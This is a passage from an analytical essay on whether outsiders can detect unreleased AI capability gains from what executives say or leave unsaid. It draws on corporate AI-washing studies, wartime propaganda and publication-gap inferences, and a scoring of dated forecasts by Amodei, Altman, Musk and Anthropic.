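Studies of Chinese companies show a similar pattern. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) covers non-financial companies listed in mainland China from 2018 to mid-2025. A company's exaggeration score barely predicted its real AI investment once the analysis accounted for lasting differences between companies. Among companies that struggled to raise money, those with higher scores tended to invest less. Share prices rose shortly after exaggerated claims and fell later, as in Li's data.

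Companies may also vary their claims by channel. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) reports that the number of mainland Chinese companies mentioning AI in quarterly earnings communications grew by more than 380% between 2022 and 2025. It argues that sophisticated firms keep legally binding reports cautious while making bolder claims in videos and on social media. An outsider who switches from reading a company's filings to watching its executives on podcasts could mistake this difference for a change in the company's message over time.

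Yang Cao, Miao Liu, Jiaping Qiu and Ran Zhao studied American companies' AI disclosures from 2010 to 2023 and concluded on the Oxford Law Blogs (2024) that those in annual reports contain useful information about future growth, efficiency and risk. The share of companies making AI disclosures rose from 2.36% to 20.02% over that period, according to Mirova's *Information in Disclosing Emerging Technologies, Evidence from AI Disclosure*. Companies that disclosed more AI risks had more volatile share prices. Annual reports carry more legal risk than remarks on a call, which may be one reason these results are more favourable than Li's.

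Companies can also understate their AI investment to hide it from rivals, which *Caught up in the AI rat race* calls *AI hushing*. The study ranks companies by how much AI investment they disclose and by how much they actually invest, and treats the gap between the ranks as exaggeration or concealment. Pressure from technologically active competitors led, on balance, to exaggeration, though in theory it could also lead to concealment. Gow and colleagues, however, found that competition made executives less willing to answer questions. The two findings are compatible if companies with strong rivals boast about AI in general but refuse to discuss details.

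### Products announced too early

Software companies have long promoted products that customers cannot yet buy. *Vaporware* is a product that a company announces well before it is ready and delivers late or never. Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao reported in 2001 that 47% of 123 important software products announced before their launch between 1985 and 1995 were more than three months late.

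Many of those companies probably intended to keep their promises. Software projects often run late, so a missed launch date is weak evidence that the announcement was a lie. The Standish Group, a research firm, surveyed 8,000 American software projects in 1995 and found that only 16% finished on time, within budget and with every planned feature. Developers cancelled more than 30%.

Some companies have a reason to mislead. An early announcement can persuade customers to wait instead of buying a competitor's product. It can also discourage a competitor from developing one. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* models this second effect with an established company and a possible rival. The company may falsely announce a product so that the rival expects a crowded market and stays out. "Suddenware" is the opposite, a product the company keeps quiet about until launch.

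Altman's remark about unreleased models better than GPT-5 could have had the same effect on customers and rivals, even if it was true. He gave no launch date that he could later be shown to have missed. Companies that do miss a date tend to lose market value. Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal found in 1997 that 101 companies lost an average of 5.25%, or about $119 million, when they announced delays to new products. Part of that drop presumably reflected lost sales rather than lost trust.

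### Applying the method to AI executives

An outsider can adapt Huang and colleagues' approach by estimating how an executive would sound given what the public already knows. The estimate should be based on the same person's earlier remarks on the same subject in the same kind of setting, and should allow for recent product launches, test results, revenue, lawsuits and fundraising. Only the part of a change in tone that these cannot explain could be a sign of something unreleased.

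A baseline is harder to establish for AI companies than for most of the companies in these studies. A listed manufacturer may go years between share offerings, which gives researchers plenty of ordinary months for comparison. AI companies that depend on outside investors may spend most months raising money or preparing to. For most of their history, OpenAI and Anthropic have also held no public earnings calls where analysts could ask the same question every quarter.

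Researchers also have far fewer statements from AI executives to work with. Larcker and Zakolyukina had 17,150 calls by chief executives, and most of the calls they flagged were still false alarms. The heads of the five leading AI companies have given perhaps a few hundred long interviews between them, in many settings and over years when the technology was changing quickly.

These studies tested whether companies' words predicted earnings, corrected accounts, patents or hiring, and none measured what an unreleased product could do. Li left out technology companies to study companies that use AI rather than sell it. Hiring records can show that a retailer is exaggerating its use of AI, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ thousands of AI specialists whether or not their latest model is a breakthrough.

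Larcker and Zakolyukina could test their method because the SEC's later allegations identified 274 of the chief executives' calls as probably deceptive. Nobody has a comparable list of surges at AI companies, with a record of what executives were saying publicly at the time. Building one requires cases in which a secret surge later became public.

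## Wartime inferences about secret weapons from speech and silence

The Second World War supplies some cases of this kind, because the victors could check their analysts' guesses against captured German records. British analysts concluded from German propaganda that Germany was building a new weapon. A Soviet physicist concluded from a gap in scientific journals that the West was working on an atomic bomb. Both were right that a secret programme existed, but they could tell much less from the evidence about how far it had got.

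### What German promises of retaliation implied

As Allied bombing of German cities grew heavier in 1943, German propagandists promised revenge. Time's *The Enemy* reported that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, had threatened a "terrible reply from Germany". According to Time's *One Fell Stroke*, Berlin radio went further and said that mankind would soon be able to blow up half the globe. Two London newspapers dismissed Goebbels's threat as pure propaganda. Their view was reasonable, since the war was going badly for Germany and its people needed hope.

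British propaganda analysts asked which lies Goebbels would avoid. The CIA's *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, a review of the main study of this work, describes their reasoning, which had two steps:

1. German propaganda would not deliberately mislead the German people about an increase in German power. Germany therefore really did have some sort of new weapon.
2. Goebbels would not promise retaliation too long before he could deliver it. The analysts assumed that he would allow himself three months at most, so the timing of his promises indicated when German leaders expected the weapon to be ready.

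This argument holds even if Goebbels was willing to lie. A promise of revenge would raise morale for a few weeks, but if none followed, he would face a disappointed public in the middle of a war. He would have faced no such penalty for an empty threat heard only in Britain. The German audience therefore made the threat more credible to the British, much as Farrell and Gibbons's model of two audiences would predict.

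### What the captured records confirmed

Alexander George, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, studied these analysts' American counterparts, who monitored German radio and press for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). His book *Propaganda Analysis* (1959) reconstructs the analysts' reasoning in 20 cases and compares their conclusions with German war documents and German officials' later testimony. George had already outlined the method in *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (1956).

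One of his main sources was Goebbels's diary. American authorities recovered nearly 6,800 pages of it in Berlin in 1945, covering January 1942 to December 1943 with many gaps, according to *Goebbels' Principles of Propaganda* (Doob, 1950). In the entry for 10 September 1943, Goebbels wrote that Hitler had told him British air raids on V-1 launching sites and on Peenemünde, where Germany developed its rockets, had set preparations back by four to eight weeks. George treats this as partial verification of the analysts' inferences about the weapon. The entry shows that the weapon was real and that German leaders had a timetable for it.

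That timetable was wrong. Adding three months and the full eight weeks to the date of the diary entry gives early February 1944, but the first V-1 flying bombs fell on London in June, a week after the Normandy landings. A promise can show when the speaker expects to deliver, but that expectation may be mistaken, so an analyst who knew exactly what Goebbels believed in September 1943 could still have expected the weapon months too early.

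Goebbels did worry about disappointing the public, as the analysts had assumed. The German Propaganda Archive quotes his diary for 18 June 1944, just after the V-1 attacks began, when Germans were already betting that the war would end within days. He feared they would blame the government if it did not, and he ordered the press and radio to cut back the revenge propaganda. Anyone judging the weapon by how much the propaganda boasted about it would have concluded that the programme was in trouble just as it began to work.

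The analysts can also infer little about a weapon's power from their first assumption. Germany launched about 9,500 V-1s and more than 3,000 V-2 rockets, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Miracle Weapons* (1943), and still surrendered within a year of the first attack. The threatened weapons existed but did not do what the threats had implied.

The British also used sources other than propaganda. The same collection includes a June 1943 British scientific intelligence report on German long-range rockets. Polish forced laborers mapped Peenemünde, and analysts of aerial photographs identified the V-2, according to an account summarised in a CIA journal. The propaganda added evidence about German leaders' expectations, which a photograph of a launching site could not show.

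### Inferences that failed

The British Air Ministry correctly identified installations in northern France as launching sites for a new type of weapon. But the missiles took so long to arrive that some highly placed Allied officers decided the sites were a "gigantic hoax", built to draw bombers away from vital targets. George quotes this from Walter Bedell Smith, Eisenhower's chief of staff.

The missed date was only weak evidence of a hoax, just as a late software launch is only weak evidence that the product doesn't exist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer thinks there is a 20% chance the sites are fake. A fake weapon will certainly miss its date, and a real one will miss it 60% of the time. When the date passes without an attack, the officer's estimate of the chance of a hoax should rise only to 29%.

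American propaganda analysts failed in a different way before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942. They were trying to work out where the Germans expected the Allies to attack, but they were asking about the wrong place. According to the CIA review, nobody had told them to look for German concern about North Africa, although British analysts had been told to. The Americans kept searching for signs that the Germans were thinking about a landing across the English Channel or in northern Europe.

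The propaganda analysts did better on Russia. In late May 1943, Bedell Smith brought back from Washington an assessment that Germany was about to attack on a "monstrous" scale to knock Russia out of the war. The analysts saw no sign of a major offensive. The records that George cites support them. In his order of 13 March, Hitler spoke only of taking the initiative in certain sectors, and in May Goebbels wrote of a "limited offensive" towards Kursk. Germany attacked on 5 July, on a much smaller scale than in the two previous summers.

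### How often the analysts were right

A simple success rate cannot settle how far to trust such inferences, because George could score only those that surviving records confirmed or refuted. That excluded inferences about plans that left no trace in the archives. For his 1956 article, he chose cases where some verification was possible.

Even some of the cases George chose remain uncertain. In 1942 the analysts noticed a change in German broadcasts to Brazil. Hitler had authorised a strong submarine attack in Brazilian waters for early August, and German submarines torpedoed five Brazilian ships on 15 August. The dates suggest that the propagandists were following the military plan, but George found no document linking the broadcasts to the plan.

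A success rate also depends on how hard the questions are. If Germany launched a major offensive in one week out of 20, an analyst who always answered "not this week" would be right 95% of the time without learning anything from the broadcasts. It is more useful to compare an analyst's success rate with that of a sensible person guessing without hearing them.

*Propanal* (Terrazas, 2021), a US Army thesis on the history of propaganda analysis, describes a Korean War report of 1 November 1950, about two weeks after Chinese troops entered North Korea. American analysts inferred from an unusual Chinese propaganda campaign that at least 100,000 soldiers had crossed the border. Other intelligence organisations were reporting 18,000 "volunteers", but the higher estimate was much closer to the truth.

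Beijing had a reason to talk because a government about to fight a large and costly war has to prepare its people, which it cannot do in secret. An AI company whose capabilities have surged lacks that reason and can stay silent until the product is ready.

Intelligence officers disagreed about propaganda analysis. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, found it useful and wanted it to continue. The agency's Office of Current Intelligence thought it should only describe the propaganda and where it was heading, and called any further conclusion "dangerous" and "hazardous". George was also cautious. He thought analysts could use propaganda to diagnose certain kinds of problem and could still improve their techniques.

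### When silence on the radio meant something

Analysts also listened for what broadcasters left out. On 6 December 1941, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the American monitoring service published its first analytic report, which warned that Japanese radio was becoming more hostile. Mercado's *FBIS Against the Axis, 1941-1945* quotes the report's observation that Radio Tokyo "makes no peace appeals", unlike in earlier periods of tension.

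Radio Tokyo had made peace appeals in previous crises, so their absence suggested that this crisis was worse. It did not indicate the time or place of an attack.

The silence of German radio before the Allied landings in Italy was much harder to interpret. Terrazas describes a monitoring mission that listened for signs that the Germans expected the landings, but heard none. If German commanders had discovered the plan, however, they would have wanted to keep their knowledge off the air so they could surprise the invaders. Silence was almost equally likely whether they knew or not, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1.

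### The missing papers on nuclear fission

German chemists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, in December 1938. Physicists in several countries soon published research on it, and newspapers discussed its military uses. According to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, it was common knowledge in 1939 that a bomb of enormous power had come closer.

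Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how a few physicists tried in the spring of 1939 to stop the publication of papers that would teach others about chain reactions. Hans von Halban, Frédéric Joliot and Lew Kowarski still published their results in *Nature* that year, and more than a year passed before Western physicists collectively stopped publishing on the subject. By then, any physicist who followed it knew roughly how many papers to expect.

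Georgy Flerov had a particular reason to look for them. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without an outside trigger, and announced it in the American *Physical Review*. The finding was of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists, as Ptak points out, yet it dropped out of public view after publication.

In 1942 Flerov, a lieutenant in the Soviet air force, got hold of some recent foreign journals. Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, says that he found no articles on nuclear subjects and concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb in secret. In April he wrote to Stalin. According to Wikiwand's *Georgy Flerov*, he pointed to the silence in the United States, Britain and Germany and urged the Soviet Union to "build the uranium bomb without delay".

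### Why this silence was informative

A single laboratory may stop publishing because its leader falls ill or loses interest, but laboratories in several countries are far less likely to all drop a new and exciting subject at once. The field was also small enough for their absence to be noticeable. According to a later article in a CIA journal, about 30 scientists did the experimental work that led from the discovery of fission to the first nuclear reactor.

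An invented example shows how much each fact changes the probability of a secret bomb programme. Flerov initially thinks there is a 10% chance that one exists. Such a programme would have a 90% chance of silencing the laboratories involved. Without one, any single laboratory would still have a 20% chance of publishing nothing on fission for half a year.

| What Flerov observes | Chance of this without a bomb programme | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a programme afterwards |
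|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory stops publishing on fission | 20% | 4.5 | 33% |
| Ten laboratories stop together | 5%, because the war might have silenced them all | 18 | 67% |
| Ten stop, but papers on other kinds of physics continue | 1% | 90 | 91% |

The ten laboratories could all have fallen silent for the same innocent reason, because the war was drawing physicists into other work, such as radar. The chance of such a shared cause matters far more than the number of laboratories, since the chance of ten unconnected laboratories all falling silent by coincidence would be only about one in ten million. Flerov could lower his estimate of that shared-cause chance by noticing that journals were still arriving and that nuclear articles in particular had disappeared.

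The silence showed that governments thought the subject worth hiding, but not that any had succeeded. Nobody had built a working reactor when Flerov wrote, and Enrico Fermi's group built the first that December. Germany had fallen silent too, although its government was not rushing to use fission, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. Flerov could not tell from the journals which of the three countries was serious about using fission.

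Secrecy that starts late can draw attention to what it is meant to hide. An American air attaché in Moscow in the 1950s wrote in a CIA journal about a train journey past an airfield that the Soviets had surrounded with about 50 smoke generators. He might have paid the airfield little attention without the smoke.

### How much Flerov's letter changed

The Wilson Center, which publishes documents from the Soviet programme, says that Soviet scientists and intelligence reports on the secret Anglo-American project together prodded Stalin into starting a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943. Even then, Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, had to plead with the secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, for more support. Popular accounts are less cautious and often give Flerov much of the credit for the Soviet bomb.

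Soviet officials had received the technical case for a bomb before Flerov wrote. In February 1941 the physicist V. A. Maslov urged the defence commissar to organise work on military uses of atomic energy, citing research published mostly abroad (Maslov, 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*). In April the Radium Institute, asked to assess related proposals from Maslov and his colleagues, replied that practical use of this energy was a "more or less distant prospect".

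Soviet officials already knew from open papers that a bomb might be possible. Flerov's letter gave them a new reason to act, because the missing papers suggested that other countries were trying to build one. But spies were reporting the same thing in more detail, and Scientific Russia says that the authorities recalled Flerov from the front in 1943, once intelligence had confirmed the Western work. His letter probably helped, but there is little reason to think that it would have been enough without the spies.

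The two kinds of evidence did strengthen each other. A lieutenant is unlikely to have seen the spies' reports, so his inference from the journals was independent of theirs. The Terrazas thesis cites a RAND recommendation to keep propaganda analysts separate from political analysts to preserve this kind of independence. The drawback, as the failure over North Africa shows, is that analysts who know nothing of other intelligence may not know what to look for.

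### Applying the same tests to AI companies

These cases suggest several conditions for a sound inference. AI companies meet few of them.

| Condition | In wartime | For AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| A false promise would soon hurt the speaker | Goebbels feared a disappointed German public | Many claims have no date, and customers have tolerated contradictions |
| One person controls what the organisation says | Goebbels directed nearly all German propaganda | Executives, researchers and press offices all speak |
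| There is a regular earlier record | Physicists had published openly on fission | Companies choose which results to publish |
| Several independent sources stop together | Physicists in several countries fell silent | Each company has its own schedule of releases |
| Innocent causes are unlikely | Nuclear papers in particular disappeared | Competition, lawsuits and share offerings can all explain silence |

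Goebbels's control of the German press and broadcasts made the analysts' work much easier. Essentially everything in them came from him, according to a review of his biography in a CIA journal, so analysts could treat a change of wording as deliberate. Outsiders could not assume the same of the teasers from OpenAI employees that Altman played down in January 2025.

But competing speakers also provide evidence that a single speaker cannot. The same review says that Nazi propaganda was so consistent that analysts had little chance to detect disagreements among the leaders, and that detecting them became a main aim of later work on Communist propaganda. AI companies, by contrast, contradict one another in public. If rivals with different incentives all changed their message in the same month, one company's need for money would be a weaker explanation.

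AI companies also keep secrets less well than wartime governments did. Their employees move to competitors and talk to reporters, and many of their models go on sale within months. Altman said publicly that OpenAI had models better than GPT-5, whereas the American government kept the existence of its bomb project secret until 1945. Outsiders may therefore learn of an AI surge from a leak or a product before they could infer it from silence. This would change if companies started keeping their best models to themselves for years.

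The closest equivalent to Flerov's gap would be if, within a few months, several rival companies stopped publishing on a subject they had all covered regularly but kept publishing on related ones. Outsiders could reasonably conclude that the subject had become too valuable or too dangerous to discuss, but they would not know whether any of the companies had succeeded.

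## Executives' dated forecasts, scored

Anyone can check a dated forecast once the date has passed, without leaked or private records. AI executives have made only a few that were specific enough to score. Scoring them fairly requires judging direction, date and definition separately, because an executive can be right about the direction but wrong about the date, and may be tempted to redefine the forecast's terms afterwards.

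### Amodei's 90% forecast

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and said "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months AI may be writing "essentially all of the code", although programmers would still have to specify what the software should do. The 90 percent forecast has a firm window, from June to September 2025. He qualified the twelve-month forecast with "may", so it would not be contradicted if AI fell short.

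He did not say whose code he meant. That October, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, considered the possibilities in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* "Merged" code is code that a company has accepted into a shared code base.

| Reading of "the code" | Greenblatt's judgement in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| All professional software engineering | Further from true than any reading limited to Anthropic |
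| Merged code across Anthropic | About 50% written by AI |
| Merged code on particular Anthropic teams | About 90%, but only on a minority of teams |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50%, but hard to measure |

A "world" in which AI writes the code sounds like the first reading. Greenblatt scored the second, which is more favorable to Amodei and closer to what people usually mean by the code an engineer has written. His 50% is an informed estimate based partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, and he had no official count to check it against.

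Amodei defended the forecast anyway. In September 2025 he said that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. The next month he told Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. Journalists reported that answer, but when Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true "on many teams", not uniformly.

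The second answer is a much weaker claim, because if three of ten equally productive teams were at 90% and the other seven at 33%, the company as a whole would be at 50%. Greenblatt, who did not blame the journalists, concluded that people should put little trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks, even on a question this simple, unless Anthropic backed them with an official, precise statement.

He also estimated how much the miss should count against Amodei. A window of three to six months suggests that Amodei put the chance of success by the sixth month at around 65%, and the chance of failure at 35%. Greenblatt thought he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei if he had written down his own odds in advance. One bit means that he gave failure twice the probability that Amodei did, so he must have put it at 70% or slightly more. This is a modest win, since good forecasters lose by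 that much quite often.

### When the share reached 90%

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin cites an Anthropic post that put Claude's share of merged code at 80%. In a securities filing that October, Anthropic said that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

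On the charitable reading, Amodei was right about the direction but about a year too early. The change took up to 18 months instead of three to six. Greenblatt, the sceptic, had guessed nine to fifteen months, so he was probably a little early too. The literal reading covers everybody's code, so Anthropic's figures cannot show that the forecast has come true.

The share of code is also a poor measure of what AI contributes. Suppose a company's engineers write 1,000 lines a week by hand, then also start having an AI write 9,000 lines of minor tools that nobody would have bothered to write before. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the engineers' own work has not changed. In late 2025 Greenblatt guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive. One commenter on his post found this estimate surprisingly low because engineers at a good company remain responsible for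 the quality of the code they merge.

### Agents in the workforce

Altman wrote in *Reflections* that agents may join the workforce in 2025. If we ignore the "may", his sentence contains two predictions: that agents would start doing real work, and that they would materially change what companies produce.

The first forecast came true for programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had annualized revenue of more than $500 million by September 2025, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). General-purpose agents did much worse. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July, struggled to win widespread use.

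The second prediction has less support. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy was calling agents "slop". Two months later, after trying newer ones, he described a magnitude-9 earthquake in his profession. Wiblin reports that tens of thousands of other programmers had a similar experience that December, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the effect on companies' output therefore probably came in 2026. Altman was still closer than many outsiders. Wiblin, who follows the subject for a living, says very useful agents arrived about a year earlier than he would have guessed.

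### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI set itself the goals of creating an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman said on the livestream that "we think it is plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said of the dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them".

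OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an intern means an AI system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of them long enough to occupy a skilled researcher for several days. The post gives several figures from inside the company:

- Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Until June, their total running time had been shorter than the humans'.
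- The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.
- Researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company also had much more computing power by then.
- Over six months, more than half of the tasks of four to eight hours that agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention.

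The first two figures measure how much researchers used agents, and the third measures how many experiments they ran. None measures how well the agents did research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the first figure as three days of research output for each human day, but OpenAI had counted how long the agents ran. The last figure is the most relevant to the definition. It is consistent with the definition because an intern works under direction, but agents that usually needed help with an afternoon's work were some way from handling a few days of work alone.

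Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. An AI classifier even judged whether an agent had succeeded at a task. Altman had originally described the intern as running on hundreds of thousands of chips, but the September definition doesn't specify a scale, so it allowed a lower standard than some listeners may have expected.

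The claim still has some support beyond the announcement. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information before the deadline that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. He works for the company, but he was comparing the model with people he might otherwise have supervised. OpenAI also published the intervention rate, which it could have left out. It seems fair to score the goal as met on time, though under a definition that made it easier to meet.

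The qualifications were gone by the end of the month. *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Altman's version of the claim from OpenAI's developer conference on 29 September, which omits who did the measuring and how often people had to step in.

### Musk's "next year"

Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly list of scored forecasts, judges this mostly false, with the caveat that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to evaluate. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as AI "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". That forecast will be false if, at the end of 2026, some human is still better than AI at even one kind of work.

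Someone who says "next year" every year will be right eventually, so a fair score has to count the earlier misses. The usual method is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Suppose an event happens in the tenth year. A forecaster who had said 99% every year would average 0.88, while one who had said 10% every year would average 0.09, even though only the first expected the event in the year it happened.

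After missing his first date, Musk set a new one and became more confident, going from "probably" to "for sure". A forecaster learning from the miss would normally have become less sure.

### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

Anthropic's most important forecast is still unresolved. In March 2025 it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", meaning the "country of geniuses" that Amodei had defined the year before. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic was the only AI company with an official date, and its co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that it still held roughly this view.

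The strength of the forecast varies between Anthropic's documents. The phrase "we expect" comes from a blog post about the company's advice to the White House, which attributes the expectation to Amodei's 2024 essay. The essay said only that powerful AI "could" come as early as 2026. The advice said that it "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but also that it "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt decided that a fair reading was a probability of about 50% for early 2027.

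He then proposed a test. Powerful AI as Amodei describes it should be able to do three things:

1. Automate AI research and development completely or almost completely, so that progress without human help is at least as fast as it would be with human labour.
2. Do virtually all the remote research work of any one company or laboratory, in most scientific fields.
3. Do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though there might not be enough chips to do them all at once.

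If AI obviously could do none of these at the start of July 2027, the forecast would have failed. The first is the easiest to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies. Outsiders might have to wait longer if a company didn't release its best model.

In November 2025 Greenblatt put the chance of success at about 6%, mainly because of a trend measured by METR. METR tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. If the trend continued, that length would reach about 16 hours by the end of 2026, far short of what automating a company's engineering would require. Automated engineering would also not be enough by itself. He estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only 70%, because research also needs chips, ideas and judgement.

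Anthropic had named no intermediate milestones, so Greenblatt worked backwards from powerful AI arriving in March 2027 to what an observer should see before then.

| Date | What the forecast seems to require inside an AI company |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers work 1.8 times as fast; AI usually succeeds at tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; AI usually succeeds at two-week tasks |
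| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast; AI usually succeeds at tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI does all or virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does all or virtually all AI research and development |

He himself expected December 2026 to look like the first row.

Anthropic was roughly on this schedule at the start, if its staff judged their own speed correctly. In a survey that AI Futures Project cites, their median estimate was that AI had doubled their coding speed. But people tend to overestimate this, and a METR trial had found that early-2025 tools slowed experienced programmers down. By September, OpenAI's intervention rate was still far from the third row. Anthropic may have been further ahead. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is some reason to think that progress there had sped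 up.

Progress towards the definition has been uneven. AI already proves previously unproven theorems, and an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a well-known geometry conjecture in May 2026. AI was doing less well at messier work when Wiblin surveyed it in July. An AI managing a café in Stockholm had obtained the permits and hired two baristas, but its bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

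Greenblatt should lose a lot of credibility if powerful AI arrives on time, and Anthropic should lose some if it does not. The losses differ in size because Anthropic gave on-time arrival about eight times the probability that Greenblatt did (50% against 6%), while he gave a miss less than twice the probability that Anthropic did (94% against 50%).

### Revisions in 2026

Greenblatt's forecast moved closer to the executives' within a few months. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering), he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Several new models in a row had beaten his expectations.

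He also said he had underestimated AI on software tasks where it can easily check its own work. He had expected it to handle such tasks at about four times the length that METR measured, but the true figure looked more like 20 times. An AI that can write its own tests can keep correcting itself for as long as it has computing power, so an occasional bad decision does little harm. He now thought public models could complete half of such tasks even when they would take a person somewhere between a month and several years, provided the work needed few new ideas.

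Other outsiders also moved their forecasts earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project forecasts when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group had moved its forecasts later during 2025, so this change partly reversed that one. Wiblin brought his own expectations forward by about a year.

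The gap between insiders and outsiders is now narrower, at least for 2028. X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Clark put the chance that AI could do research and development entirely by itself before 2029 at more than 60%. That is a little over twice Greenblatt's figure for a similar milestone, though "more than" could mean a much higher number. Clark's date is also later than early 2027, for what is arguably an easier achievement.

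### Outside forecasters over the same period

Outsiders also made many errors. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, included many numerical predictions. In a separate survey, a wider group of forecasters made predictions about the end of 2025. SWE-bench Verified tests AI on fixing real software faults.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: best SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
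| Survey: best score on the same test by the end of 2025 | 88% | 81% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*: a leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
| Survey: combined revenue of the leading AI companies | About half the actual figure | | Too slow |

AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress on its quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. For Amodei's 90% forecast, progress was about a third as fast as predicted, because what he expected to take six months took 18. One forecast is too few to show that executives are worse forecasters, but this one gives no sign that access to Anthropic's models and records made Amodei more accurate.

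Both groups underestimated revenue. The survey's forecasts were too low by a factor of about two, and Amodei, who could see Anthropic's accounts, thought in February 2026 that the company's revenue growth would slow, just as it was speeding up. These results don't fit the view that executives exaggerate everything while independent observers stay realistic.

People who make bold short-term forecasts are often enthusiastic about AI, whoever employs them. Most of the predictions scored in *2025 in AI predictions* overestimated that year's progress, including one outsider's claim that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. The list notes that people who expect little progress are less likely to make notable predictions. But Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, correctly predicted that no single system would manage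 more than four tasks on an agreed list by the end of 2025.

### What an accurate forecast shows

An executive's correct forecast does not by itself show that he had seen unreleased work, because an outsider might have made the same forecast by extrapolating from public data.

Anyone could have made a forecast close to OpenAI's for its research intern without knowing about its unreleased models. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI completes about half the time, and Greenblatt's figures from autumn 2025 imply that this was then about three hours. Wiblin says that it had been doubling every four months. Eleven months at that rate would multiply it by 6.7, to about 20 hours, or two and a half working days. At the slower rate that Greenblatt assumed, it would reach about 11 hours, or one and a half working days. Anyone could therefore have predicted in October 2025 that the measure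 would reach between one and a half and two and a half working days by the following September. METR's tasks are tidier than real research, but this estimate is close to OpenAI's definition of a research intern.

OpenAI could also influence whether its forecasts came true. Altman called the two goals the "core thrust of our research program", so the company could move people and chips towards meeting them. Meeting such a goal on time is useful evidence that a company can plan its own work, but weak evidence that it can predict developments outside its control.

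A correct forecast is weak evidence of inside knowledge if someone following public trends would probably have made it too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that an executive's forecasts draw on useful inside knowledge, and that he would be right 80% of the time with that knowledge and 60% of the time by following public trends. One correct forecast then raises the chance that he has inside knowledge from 10% to only 13%. For a less predictable outcome, which he would forecast correctly 60% of the time with inside knowledge and 10% of the time from public trends, a correct forecast raises it to 40%.

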